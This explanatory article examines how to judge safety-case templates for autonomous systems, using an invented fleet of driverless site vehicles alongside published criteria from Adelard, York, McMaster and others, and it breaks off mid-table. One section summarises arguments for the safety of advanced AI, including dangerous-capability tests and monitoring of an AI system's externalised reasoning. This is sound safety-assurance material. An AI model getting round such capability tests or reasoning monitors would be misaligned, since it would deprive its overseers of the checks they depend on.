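# How to judge safety-case templates for autonomous systems

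## What is a safety-case template?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants, and now also write them for autonomous systems, such as vehicles, drones and robots that work without a person continuously at the controls. A safety-case template is a reusable outline of such an argument, or of a large part of one. It sets out the claims a case of its kind usually needs and the sort of evidence that could support them. Engineers instantiate the template, meaning they fill it in with the claims and evidence for their own system.

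A safety case is defined for a particular use and environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) quotes Britain's defence standard on safety management, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for one application in one environment. A delivery vehicle that is safe at low speed inside a fence may be dangerous on a public road, so a safety case for the fenced site does not cover the road. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers arguments about other properties, such as security.

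*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to three industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. Japan's representative had told the forum in March that the drafts relied less on pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

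### Who writes the case and who accepts it

The developer or manufacturer normally writes the safety case, because it holds the design documents and test results. Somebody else must accept it. In British defence practice this is the duty holder, who is legally responsible for accepting the residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place). In other industries it may be a regulator. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of templates at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They define a system as "acceptably safe" when it meets its safety requirements well enough for the duty holder to accept the residual risk. Typically the developer must show that the risk is tolerable and also as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means that the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate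 to the benefit.

A safety case has at least two kinds of reader. Engineers use it to plan and check their work. A duty holder, who may have no technical training, uses it to decide whether to take responsibility for possible injuries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third group, the oversight bodies that would keep a register of approved cases and compare successive versions.

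Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues report in *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* that developers had clearly built the industrial safety cases they saw late in the project, to convince a certifier, and that manufacturers regarded the work as a necessary evil. Most industrial cases are confidential, so this is an informed impression, not a survey. Such late starts are part of the reason templates appeal, because a team that has an outline on the first day can plan its tests around the claims it will later have to defend.

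### A running example: 20 vehicles on a site

This invented example is based on one of the uses Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind, a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass. Twenty of these vehicles work on one site. Each meets pedestrians 50 times a day, so the fleet has 1,000 encounters a day. Some pedestrians maintain the vehicles and know how they move, while others are visitors who may not realise that nobody is driving.

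A learned sensor detects the pedestrians. It consists of a camera and a machine-learning program that its developers trained on labelled images. A guard, which is a separate part of the system and contains no machine learning, watches the sensor and the surroundings and can stop the vehicle. The part of the safety case that concerns pedestrians has a top claim and three sub-claims:

- Top claim: the vehicles are acceptably safe around pedestrians on this site.
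- Sensor claim: the learned sensor detects pedestrians in the vehicle's path reliably enough and early enough.
- Guard claim: the guard recognises when the vehicle is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe, including when the sensor is working badly.
- Stopping claim: when the guard orders a stop, the vehicle stops in time and creates no new danger by stopping.

The three sub-claims follow Adelard's template for safety monitors, which has one claim each for the sensor, the guards and the recovery action. A full case for the site would need many more, such as claims about collisions with ordinary lorries, loads that fall off, and the mechanics who work on the vehicles.

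### How claims, arguments and evidence fit together

Most safety cases use one of two notations. The first is Claims, Arguments, Evidence, or CAE. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that can be true or false, an argument is the approach that connects the claim to its support, and evidence is a reference to something like a reliability report. No single test could confirm that the vehicles are "acceptably safe around pedestrians", so engineers break that claim into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each of the lowest claims.

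Bloomfield and colleagues use five standard steps for this, drawn from an analysis of real safety cases. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, as the top claim above divides into sensor, guard and stopping. Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, so trials on one vehicle can stand for all 20 if the vehicles are alike. Concretion makes a loose term exact, so that "early enough" becomes a distance in metres. Calculation works out a value. Suppose a vehicle moves at 5 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. It covers 2.5 metres before the brakes act and 5² / (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres while braking, so the sensor must detect a person standing in the vehicle's path from at least 7.5 metres away. Evidence incorporation attaches a document, such as the report of the braking trials, to the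 claim it directly supports.

The other notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements, most of which have a close counterpart in CAE.

| Role in the case | CAE | GSN | On the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer asserts | Claim | Goal | The vehicle stops in time |
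| How the support connects to it | Argument | Strategy | Argue separately about sensor, guard and stopping |
| The facts underneath | Evidence | Solution | Report of the braking trials |
| What the developer takes as true without support | Claim left unsupported | Assumption | The fence keeps children out |
| The setting in which the claim holds | Text attached to the claim | Context | Site map and speed limit |

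The sixth GSN element, the justification, records why the author thought a claim or strategy was appropriate. Arrows join the elements into a diagram, and the rules forbid loops, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

Writing an argument in either notation does not make it sound. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that GSN documents what its author asserts but does not establish that it is true. Wassyng and colleagues complain that a tree of claims usually omits the reasoning, showing which sub-claims sit under a claim but not why they are enough. At the site, if the guard also relies on a camera, low winter sun could blind the guard and the sensor together. Trials in ordinary light might support all three sub-claims, and the top claim would still be false. In CAE, a side claim can state why the sub-claims are enough, but Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they often leave side claims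 out of their diagrams for brevity and that a real case would have to state them.

### Template, pattern and framework

Writers in the field do not use "template" consistently. Wassyng and colleagues distinguish a template from a pattern by its completeness. A template outlines an entire safety case, including the evidence that each lowest-level claim needs and the criteria that the evidence must meet. A pattern is a smaller piece of argument that engineers use inside a case. Lee and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between a blueprint for a whole case and a modular fragment that engineers can combine with others. An argument that a guard compensates for a weak sensor is a pattern in this sense, because engineers could use it in a case for a drone or a warehouse robot as well as for the vehicles on the site.

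The GSN standard gives the word a much narrower meaning. Its "template argument" is a pattern with nothing left to develop, plus a table of data. The standard's example is an argument that a piece of software makes an acceptable contribution to each hazard of an aircraft system. The author draws the argument once, and the table lists each pairing of software and hazard, such as brake-control software with runway overrun or fuel-control software with fuel starvation. This saves pages of repeated diagrams and suits arguments that are identical apart from the names.

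Adelard's templates fit neither definition exactly. The five main ones cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, the safety monitor, the learned sensor, and changes to the system over time. Each covers a large part of a case, and a short top-level argument joins them. Its claims are that the requirements capture everything needed for safety, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will go on meeting them. The set is not a complete outline of a case. Bloomfield and colleagues list what they left for later, including most of the human side of the system and the computing platforms that run the learned software.

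An assurance framework is broader than a template or a pattern. It is a body of guidance that may combine templates with processes, checklists and rules for evidence. One example is UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. Bloomfield and colleagues class it as an approach that sets high-level objectives and lets the developer choose how to show that the system meets them.

### From a form with blanks to scaffolding

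Templates also differ in how much of the work they do for the user, and this matters more for judging them than what they are called. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two extremes. One is like a legal template for a will, where the drafter has done all the thinking and the user enters names and sums. The other is like a Microsoft Word template, which handles the routine parts so that the user can concentrate on the hard ones. They place their own work towards the second extreme and call it scaffolding. It provides generic structures that help users develop and communicate their own understanding, with a discussion of the issues at each step and suggestions for evidence.

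For the site, a form would contain a line such as "The sensor detects __ per cent of pedestrians at __ metres; see report __." Scaffolding would contain the sensor claim in general terms, followed by several pages on how a team might support it. Those pages would cover whether the training images resemble the site in rain and at dusk, how simulated trials compare with real ones, and what a detection score implies about the risk to a person.

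The template that Wassyng and colleagues propose is closer to the form. They imagine a manufacturer that has written good cases for two similar products, say an insulin pump and a pump for painkillers. The template keeps the parts that the two cases share as fixed structure, turns the parts that differ into options, and replaces each piece of evidence with a description of the evidence required and how good it must be. Developers then know in advance how an assessor will judge their case, and two assessors are more likely to reach the same verdict. Scaffolding provides much less of that consistency, since two competent teams could build quite different cases on it.

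But the method depends on having successful cases to generalise from. Medical pumps resemble one another, and people have made them for decades. For autonomous systems with machine learning, Bloomfield and colleagues found few standards, most of them unproven in practice. Anyone drawing up a form for such systems today would have to guess at many of the fixed parts, and those guesses would look like settled practice. Scaffolding is the better choice for now, although it relies heavily on the user's skill.

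### What machine learning changes

Conventional engineering starts from a specification. The site's engineers can specify that a vehicle must stop for pedestrians, but they cannot formally describe every camera image that contains one. A person may crouch behind a crate or carry a ladder that hides their head. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat the training data as the source of most of the sensor's detailed requirements. If very few of the training images show someone crouching, a requirement is missing, and a reviewer who reads only the written specification will not notice.

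The sensor's rules for recognising a person come from training rather than from a programmer. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that with a neural network, the reviewer may be able to trace it only to the whole network or to a broad set of training data. Tests can show that the sensor detected certain people on certain days, but not how it will respond to the next person. Lee and colleagues argue that this undermines the classical safety case, which assumes well-understood components and the same output for the same input. They are thinking mainly of generative models, which suppliers may change without notice. The problem is milder for the site's sensor because it has one narrow task and its operator decides when to update it.

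Developers also retrain a sensor when new data arrive or when they find a fault, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect these updates to come faster than the usual review and sign-off process can comfortably handle. After each retraining, developers have to measure performance again, and earlier simulations and field trials may no longer apply.

A template is attractive because the same difficulties arise with every learned sensor and few requirements engineers know machine learning well. With a template, specialists can write down the awkward questions once for everybody. A clear outline also helps a team find the claims affected when the sensor changes.

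Bloomfield and colleagues remark that their requirements template looks much like one for a system without autonomy, and that there is "nothing remarkable" in the structure of their monitor argument. The difficulty lies in the reasoning and the evidence, which a template can prompt for but cannot supply. The risk is that a team can fill in every box and still not know whether the sensor will detect a crouching visitor. The team can also retrain the sensor, change the version number in the document and leave every claim unchanged, even though the trial reports supporting the sensor claim describe a model that no longer runs on any of the 20 vehicles.

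## What criteria have been proposed?

The five published lists of criteria below can help in judging a safety-case template, but only two are specifically about templates. The other three concern patterns, finished cases and single arguments, so some of their criteria need adapting and at least one does not apply to templates.

### Adelard's six criteria

Bloomfield and colleagues drew up six criteria for deciding whether their templates would be acceptable to the defence laboratory that commissioned them and to other users:

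- Usability: the templates guide users without constraining them or stopping them from thinking beyond the outline.
- Understanding and focus: they help an engineer or decision maker with the key challenges.
- Communication to stakeholders: they help a team present the main risks and issues, including to people without technical training.
- Coverage of technical issues: they make a convincing argument for deployment and for continuing use, and they deal with known problems, areas of uncertainty and counterarguments.
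- Feasibility: a team can actually produce the evidence for the claims, and can build such a system at all.
- Scope: it is clear what the overall template covers, and the templates help a team to work out the scope of its own case.

Coverage is the broadest of these criteria. Trials before service might justify putting the 20 vehicles to work on the site, but the argument for keeping them there must still hold each time the sensor is retrained. Bloomfield and colleagues call the counterarguments "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt a claim or the reasoning or evidence that supports it. In 2020 they held two workshops where British defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany helped find some.

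Feasibility covers the system as well as the evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues added a further criterion, for their requirements template alone, that the requirements themselves must be feasible, because the requirements in a safety case become the baseline for judging the design. If they include a sensor that detects every pedestrian in all weather, no design will pass.

The scope criterion is easy to overlook. Adelard's templates assume that vehicles have only passive defences, such as armour plating, so safety seldom conflicts with the mission. A team whose vehicle must keep moving under attack could not simply reuse the claim that stopping is the safe response.

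The list has no weights or pass marks. In February 2021 Bloomfield and colleagues described their validation of the templates against it as "ongoing". They reported that a wide audience had received the templates well, and planned next to instantiate them for a specific autonomous vehicle. A good reception is some evidence of usability and clear communication, but weak evidence of feasibility, because a reader can approve of an outline without having to find any data for it. Lee and colleagues, writing five years later, call the templates influential, but this reputation does not show that a case built on them was sound.

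### The York criteria for patterns

Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues set four criteria for safety argument patterns they had developed at the University of York (*Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, 2011). The patterns should be easy for software teams to understand and apply. They should be flexible enough for any safety-critical software. The resulting argument should focus on how the software could contribute to a hazard and how the team controls that contribution. Finally, it should be easy to judge whether the argument is sufficient.

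The focus on hazards is meant to keep out material that teams add "just in case". On the site, the safety case would include a certificate showing that the programmers followed a style guide only if someone could link it to a way the software might cause a vehicle to hit a person.

After applying their own patterns to two real systems, Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the patterns met all four criteria, though they wanted clearer guidance on how to fill them in. They also judged the patterns on a criterion outside those four, whether using them reveals assurance deficits. These are gaps in knowledge or evidence that leave a safety claim less than certain, such as an untested component or a design model that may not match the real environment. Hawkins and colleagues regarded finding such gaps early in a project as the most important result of the work.

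This unlisted criterion may be the most useful of the York set for systems with machine learning. While filling in a template for the site, a team may find that nobody knows how the sensor performs in low winter sun, and it can then act on that gap. If the team finishes with no open questions, a shallow template is a more likely explanation than a perfect sensor.

### What a template has to contain

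Wassyng and colleagues list contents, while the others mostly list qualities. They expect any good assurance case to include assumptions, context, strategies and justifications, all familiar from GSN, as well as the argument that the sub-claims are enough. They also name four essentials for a template. Two come from their definition of a template: a description of the evidence that each lowest-level claim needs, and acceptance criteria for that evidence. The other two are that the reasoning must handle optional branches and must be even more explicit than in a finished case.

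Insulin pumps show why a template needs optional branches. Some take glucose readings directly from a meter, some let the user type them in, and some allow both. A template for all of them needs a branch for each input method, and the reasoning has to remain valid whichever branches a manufacturer keeps.

The demand for explicit reasoning arises because a template is written before the product exists, and a team will eventually want to use evidence that the template's author didn't expect. Suppose a template requires field trials at dusk and the team has only simulated ones. If the template lists only "dusk trials", the team can't tell whether the simulated trials are good enough. It needs the template to explain that the trials are meant to expose errors caused by camera noise in poor light, so that it can check whether its simulator reproduces that noise.

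A reviewer can check this list quickly because each item is either in the template or missing. But an item can be present and useless. For example, "The sensor detects at least 90 per cent of pedestrians" is an explicit acceptance criterion, but it would allow 100 misses a day in 1,000 daily encounters.

### Chowdhury's twelve criteria for finished cases

In *Assurance Case Templates*, a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Chowdhury (2021) proposed twelve criteria for judging finished assurance cases rather than templates. Alan Wassyng supervised the thesis, so its ideas are not independent of the previous list. Five criteria concern structure: correct use of the notation, traceability to design documents and test results, robustness to change, understandability, and efficiency for the people who write and review the case. Seven concern content: a convincing basis, rigour, the quality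 of the hazard analysis, completeness, the handling of repeated arguments, reduction of risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and confidence in the argument as a whole.

Six of the twelve criteria apply to a template almost unchanged. A reviewer can check an outline's notation, layout and efficiency before anyone has filled it in. Robustness matters at least as much in a template as in a case. For example, retraining the site's sensor should affect only the branch under the sensor claim. Wassyng and colleagues recommend keeping product-specific parts as low in the structure as possible for this reason. Rigour applies wherever the template includes reasoning. A convincing basis requires, among other things, a top claim that a team could establish, and Chowdhury rejects "System X is safe" because it fails this test. It also requires protection against confirmation bias, the habit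 of looking only for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Templates have an advantage here because their authors can set the acceptance criteria before any results exist.

Another five criteria apply to a template only as requirements it sets for the future case. There are no test reports to trace yet, but the template can require every report to carry the version number of the sensor. It cannot contain a good hazard analysis for a site its author has never seen, but it can set minimum qualifications for the analysts, name acceptable methods and require a comparison with lists of known hazards. It can also reserve a place for the ALARP argument and state when a ready-made argument may be repeated.

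Chowdhury distinguishes three situations that call for different arguments for completeness. Nobody can be certain of having listed every hazard on a site, so a team that claims to have done so has to show how it searched and answer the objections. The possible camera images are easy to define but far too numerous to test, so the team needs an argument for testing a selection. With only 20 vehicles, the team can inspect the brakes on every one. A template should include a note on which kind of argument each "all" or "every" requires.

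Confidence does not carry over. It depends on the evidence for a particular system, and a template has none.

### Ratings for arguments about advanced AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes sixteen arguments that a developer might use to show that an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe is safe. It rates each argument as weak, moderate or strong on three scales.

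| Scale | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicality | Needs research breakthroughs of a kind not yet seen in the field | Needs research of a kind that has been making steady progress | Needs no fundamental research; a leading AI company could implement it within a year |
| Maximum strength | Only supplements stronger arguments | Can bring the risk down to an acceptable level together with others of similar strength | Can bring the risk down to an acceptable level alone |
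| Scalability | Applies only to systems below the moderate level | Applies to systems that automate at least half of cognitive tasks, by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies | Applies to systems whose output people cannot consistently and reliably evaluate |

One of the sixteen arguments relies on tests of dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in a computer network's security. If a system fails these tests by a wide margin, even after training meant to bring out the ability, the developer has strong grounds to say it cannot do the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues therefore rated the argument's maximum strength high. They rated its scalability weak because a system able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities. None of the sixteen arguments received top marks on all three scales.

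Unlike Adelard's list, these scales describe what each grade means. Practicality corresponds closely to Adelard's feasibility, and a reviewer could apply the same three grades to the evidence that a template requires. Scalability has no close counterpart for a sensor with one narrow task. The nearest question on the site would be whether the argument could still hold after a move from the fenced roads to a public one.

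### The lists side by side

The table sorts the items under four tests: whether a template guides engineers, whether it helps people without technical training see the remaining risk, whether it supports a sound argument for deployment, and whether a team can produce the evidence.

| List | Guidance | Communication | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Usability; understanding and focus; scope | Communication to stakeholders | Coverage of technical issues | Feasibility |
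| Hawkins and colleagues | Ease of use; flexibility | Ease of judging sufficiency | Focus on hazards | None |
| Wassyng and colleagues | Optional branches | Context; strategies; justifications | Assumptions; explicit argument | Description of evidence; acceptance criteria |
| Chowdhury | Robustness; efficiency; repeated arguments | Notation; understandability | Convincing basis; rigour; hazard analysis; completeness; ALARP; confidence | Traceability |
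| Clymer and colleagues | None | None | Maximum strength; scalability | Practicality |

Some of these placements are debatable. Ease of judging sufficiency, for example, depends on the argument as well as on its presentation.

In the communication column, only the criteria from Bloomfield and colleagues mention a non-technical audience. Chowdhury wants all stakeholders to understand the case, but his advice is about fonts, colours, page layout and the consistent use of patterns. Following it helps an engineer find the sensor claim, but a duty holder would still not learn how likely a vehicle is to injure somebody.

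The evidence column combines two questions. Wassyng and colleagues want the template to make clear what evidence a team needs and how good it must be, while Bloomfield and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues are concerned with whether anyone can produce it. A template can do well on the first question and badly on the second, for example by specifying in detail a year of field trials in snow for a site that has snow on two days a year. Wassyng and colleagues accept that a team sometimes cannot obtain the evidence it planned for, in which case it must record the substitution and show that the alternative still supports the claim.

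### Judging the template, the case or the method

Criteria for templates and cases overlap so much that people can easily judge one and draw conclusions about the other. The site shows how a good template can produce a bad case.

Suppose the template requires trials with the kinds of people who will be present, and states that its detection argument holds only if the trials match them. The team has already completed a case for a depot where everyone on foot is trained staff in bright jackets, and where the sensor detected 99.9 per cent of people. To save time, the team copies the whole sensor branch, including the trial report, into the new case. With 1,000 encounters a day, the new case implies about one miss a day for the guard to deal with.

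But 100 of the daily encounters on the new site are with visitors, who wear dark coats, crouch to take photographs and do not know how the vehicles move. If the sensor detects only 95 per cent of them, it misses about five visitors a day as well as about one member of staff, which is six times as many people as the case implies. Yet every box in the template is filled in and the diagram has no errors, and the template even contained the condition that the team ignored.

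Chowdhury warns about this sort of mistake under the heading of repeated arguments. When a developer reuses a pattern, its context and assumptions must completely match those of the place where it is used. He suspects that developers often do not review an argument again after filling in a pattern, and an outside reviewer may not notice every reused pattern. Reuse therefore adds a risk that an argument written from scratch would not have. A template can reduce that risk by requiring the team to write down who is present at the new site, but it cannot ensure that the team checks.

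An experienced team can also build a sound case from a poor template, for example by noticing that it leaves out visitors. So a single case, good or bad, is weak evidence about its template. If several competent teams make the same mistake with one template, the template is a more likely cause.

The method used to build a template needs its own assessment. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, by Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, describes a method for turning a car-safety standard into a template. The standard lists steps in the order engineers carry them out: define the product, plan the safety work, analyse the hazards, develop a safety concept. The method reverses this order to form an argument: the claim that the team has verified the safety concept comes at the top, the claim about the hazard analysis supports it, and so on down to the definition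 of the product. This principle, called "Flip-It", applied to 218 of the standard's 349 core requirements. Other principles cover optional branches, acceptance criteria and claims that need several supports.

Chowdhury and colleagues found no requirement in ISO 26262 that they could not include in their template. This suggests that their method loses little of the standard's content, but the template still inherits any gap in the standard. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. A sensor that works as its developers trained it, but has never learned to recognise a crouching person, has not malfunctioned in that sense, so a template that follows the standard faithfully could omit this hazard.

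### Where the criteria conflict

Hawkins and colleagues want templates that suit any safety-critical software, but Wassyng and colleagues insist that each template be specific to one kind of product. Their disagreement is about acceptance criteria. A template for any software can only require "adequate" detection, whereas one for the site's vehicles can specify a distance, a light level and a posture. More flexibility therefore makes it harder to judge whether an argument is sufficient, yet the York list includes both flexibility and ease of judging sufficiency as goals.

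Simplicity conflicts with coverage in much the same way. Adelard's report is 135 pages long and still does not outline a whole case. Yet Lee and colleagues complain that existing templates, including Adelard's, cover too few kinds of claim, argument and evidence. Their own scheme has three types of claim, five of argument and seven of evidence. That range may suit a developer of general-purpose AI, but the team at the site would have to consider most of it only to set it aside. The team needs evidence that answers its question more than it needs many types of evidence.

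Chowdhury's idea of efficiency offers a partial solution. A team can make one claim that it has dealt with all the hazards, and attach a document explaining how it dealt with each, instead of drawing a separate branch for every hazard. This makes the diagram much shorter, but the diagram no longer shows the reasoning about any particular hazard, which makes it less useful to a duty holder who reads nothing else.

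The conflict between the strength of a claim and the feasibility of its evidence is harder to avoid. "The sensor detects everyone in the vehicle's path in all weathers" would strongly support the top claim, but no team could show it. A team could test "The sensor detects an upright adult at 7.5 metres in dry daylight" within weeks, but that claim leaves out rain, dusk and anyone who bends down. The team can close part of the gap by restricting the vehicles to dry daylight, which makes them less useful. Greater rigour can cause a similar problem because, as Chowdhury notes, a completely formal argument may need unrealistic assumptions.

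Separate ratings can hide this conflict. In *New report safety cases for AI*, an online discussion of the work by Clymer and colleagues, a commenter objected to the high marks that some techniques had received for both practicality and maximum strength. One was externalised reasoning, in which developers design an AI system to put its thoughts into readable language so that a monitor can check them. The commenter argued that the current version is practical but not strong, and that a strong version may come later but is not practical yet. Two high marks suggest that a single version has both qualities. The same can happen with a template if reviewers assess its argument using the ambitious sensor claim and its feasibility using the modest one, so they have to use the same wording of the claim for both.

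None of the five lists contains a rule for settling such conflicts. Two reviewers could agree about a template on all six of Adelard's criteria and still disagree about whether to use it. Chowdhury is wary of numerical scores because the choice of underlying probabilities is subjective. Weighting the criteria would also let points for a clear layout make up for evidence that nobody can collect. For feasibility, a minimum makes more sense than a score. If a team cannot produce the evidence for a claim that the deployment argument depends on, it needs to support that claim another way or narrow it, however well the template does on everything else.

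## Does the template guide engineers without thinking for them?

A template guides engineers well if it includes questions they would otherwise miss and leaves the answers to them. An outline with only headings such as "hazards" and "evidence" gives beginners too little guidance, while a form full of ready-made answers lets anyone complete it without enough thought.

### What good guidance contains

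*Safety Case Patterns*, a NASA report (Denney and Pai, 2015), lists twelve items that belong in a pattern's documentation. The three that matter most for guidance are when the pattern applies, how to apply it, and what the team still has to do afterwards. For the site's safety monitor, the first and last of these might give engineers two warnings that are missing from the diagram: the argument suits only vehicles that are safe when stationary, and the team must still show that one cause, such as low sun, cannot disable the sensor and the guard together.

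Good prompts are specific. An engineer can answer yes to "Is the evidence adequate?" without checking anything, but would have to look at the trial records to answer "How many people in the trials were crouching?" Bloomfield and colleagues accompany their templates with tables of defeaters, so that a team can check its case against known doubts, such as hazards that nobody has dealt with or tests that cover too little.

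A template should also state where the team has a choice. Denney and Pai's pattern for requirements offers three ways to support a requirement: two divide it into narrower requirements, and the third appeals directly to a method of verification, such as a test. Hawkins and colleagues criticise an earlier catalogue of software patterns for a rigid structure that left little room for new technology. Their own patterns leave the development process and design method open but fix four questions for every level of the design, from the whole system down to the code:

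- Does the software meet its safety requirements at this level?
- Are those requirements right for this level, and can the team trace them to the level above?
- Has this step of the design introduced any dangerous errors?
- What could go wrong at this level, and what have the designers done about it?

Instructions for adapting the argument are as important as the argument itself, and Bloomfield and colleagues count them as a necessary part of their scaffolding. A team that replaces the site's camera with radar, for example, needs to know which claims apply to any sensor and which only to images.

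Finally, missing evidence should be easy to see. GSN has a small triangle for an element that still contains blanks and a diamond for one that still lacks support. *A Practical Approach to develop assurance case* (Yamamoto, Morisaki and Atsumi, 2017) describes an experiment in which an undergraduate built a case from the specification for SSL/TLS, which encrypts internet connections, and listed 11 places where code had to serve as evidence. The student then searched a 3,469-line file from OpenSSL, a widely used implementation, and found code for ten of them. The missing code for the eleventh corresponded to a real vulnerability. The work took 23 hours. The experiment shows why an empty slot should stay visible until somebody has explained it, but with one student and one file, it cannot show how often the method would succeed.

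### The Wildcat case study

Hawkins and colleagues tried the York patterns on the Wildcat, an all-terrain vehicle that BAE Systems had converted to run without a driver. The prototype followed a cross-country route marked by GPS positions, chose the best path within a corridor and avoided stationary objects. When it lost the GPS signal, it estimated its position using lidar and other sensors, including an inertial measurement unit, which senses the vehicle's motion. These estimates drift, so after some time in a long tunnel the vehicle could be far from its estimated position.

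The researchers first identified possible accidents and the hazards that could lead to them, then derived safety requirements. One requirement was that the moving vehicle avoid collisions with objects. They divided this into six narrower requirements, including speed limits that would leave enough time to stop, steer or plan a new path. Of the six, they followed only the requirement for loss of GPS through the patterns.

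At this point they needed a statement that they did not have, of how the software could contribute to the hazard. The GPS requirement described what the vehicle should do, without saying whether hardware or software would do it. The researchers therefore rewrote it:

| Step | Wording, slightly simplified |
|---|---|
| System requirement | While moving, the vehicle avoids collisions with objects |
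| Requirement for loss of GPS | The vehicle keeps to its last good path until the signal returns |
| Hazard | The vehicle collides with a static object |
| Software contribution | The software fails to plan a safe path when the GPS signal is lost or blocked |
| First software requirement | During a momentary loss, the software goes on planning paths from inertial data |
| Second software requirement | If the loss lasts longer than 30 seconds, the software halts the vehicle |

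The change of wording matters because a vehicle could appear to obey the original requirement and still crash. If its estimated position has drifted two metres to the left, software that uses this estimate to follow the last good path will steer the vehicle two metres to the right of that path. The rewritten version directs engineers' attention to the planning software and the quality of its position data.

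It also led to more specific risks. Hawkins and colleagues noted that drift could make the vehicle hit a known object that its planned route avoided. Halting after 30 seconds limits that risk but creates others, since an enemy might capture a stationary military vehicle, or the drone accompanying it might lose it. The 30-second limit also needs support. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time, and a full case would have to show how far its position estimate can drift on the way.

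The analysis was incomplete because nobody had spelled out how the software could contribute to a collision. Hawkins and colleagues note that a more mature product would probably have had a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it, which would have isolated the software's contribution. The patterns may therefore add less on a project with a thorough hazard analysis. The study also stopped at the point where a team would normally present its evidence, so it shows that the patterns led to a better question but not whether evidence about the Wildcat could answer it.

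### The avionics case study

The second York study concerned a safety-critical aircraft system at a fairly early stage of software development. The software consisted of a controller, which did all the system's normal work, and a safety monitor. The monitor checked every critical command from the controller against a list of safety properties, written in a formal mathematical language, and blocked any command that would violate one.

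The team already planned to test the monitor in several ways. The patterns called for direct evidence, at every level of the design, that the software satisfied the safety properties, and this showed that most of the planned checks compared the software with something else:

| Level | Planned check | What it compares the software with |
|---|---|---|
| Whole software system | System tests | The safety properties themselves |
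| Monitor module | Module tests | The monitor's own specification |
| Detailed design | Unit tests | The design specification |
| Source code | Automated analysis | Annotations that programmers added to the code |

Only the system tests addressed the safety properties directly. If someone had left a property out of the monitor's specification, the module could pass every test and still allow a dangerous command. The other two checks had the same weakness. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the best remedy was to interpret the safety properties explicitly at each level, so that every test was clearly connected to them.

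The patterns exposed a second gap. The team had looked for new ways the software might fail only at the level of its overall architecture, and in a fairly unstructured way. The developers also said that much of their effort went into general assurance activities that did not address any particular way the software could cause harm.

Hawkins and colleagues believe that without the patterns the team might not have found these problems until later, when fixing them would have cost more. This is plausible, but no second team worked without the patterns for comparison, and the people who judged the results had helped write the patterns.

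### What beginners find difficult

The researchers on the Wildcat study had never used the patterns and had limited experience of safety cases. They found the patterns relatively easy to apply, but only after some confusion about the difference between a system requirement and a software contribution. Hawkins and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the confusion led the researchers to a distinction they needed. But another team could have copied its requirement into the space for the contribution without noticing the difference. A worked example showing both wordings would make that mistake less likely. For large systems, Hawkins and colleagues also want guidance on grouping the arguments to match the parts of the design.

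*An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow* (Yamamoto, 2014) starts from problems Yamamoto noticed while teaching software engineers to write assurance cases. It proposes patterns based on data-flow diagrams, which show where information enters a system, what processes it and where it goes. Engineers can therefore begin with a kind of drawing they already know. For a vehicle on the site, the diagram would run from the camera to the learned sensor and on to the brakes, and engineers would ask a question about each arrow, such as what happens if an image arrives late. Yamamoto evaluated the patterns himself on a single smart-card application, which is weak evidence that other engineers would find them helpful.

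In a later exercise, Yamamoto and colleagues had 14 graduate students write a case that the heating control of an electric kitchen water heater was safe. The reviewers found that many of the cases listed plenty of risks but no countermeasures. A template with a space for a countermeasure beside each risk would have made the omission obvious to the students.

### What nine practitioners said

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine people, out of 45 invited. They were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from an American federal agency and two university researchers. They had six to 25 years' experience in fields including cars, railways, medical devices and aviation. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers sorted the answers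 into themes, a third applied the themes independently, and the team dropped any theme on which the researchers did not agree well enough. The participants then rated the importance of each benefit and challenge from 1 to 5.

| Benefit of a safety case | People who raised it | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people communicate about safety | 7 | 3.86 |
| Gives a framework for thinking about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
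| Fills the gap when a new kind of system has no rules yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Is easy to engage with | 4 | 3.14 |

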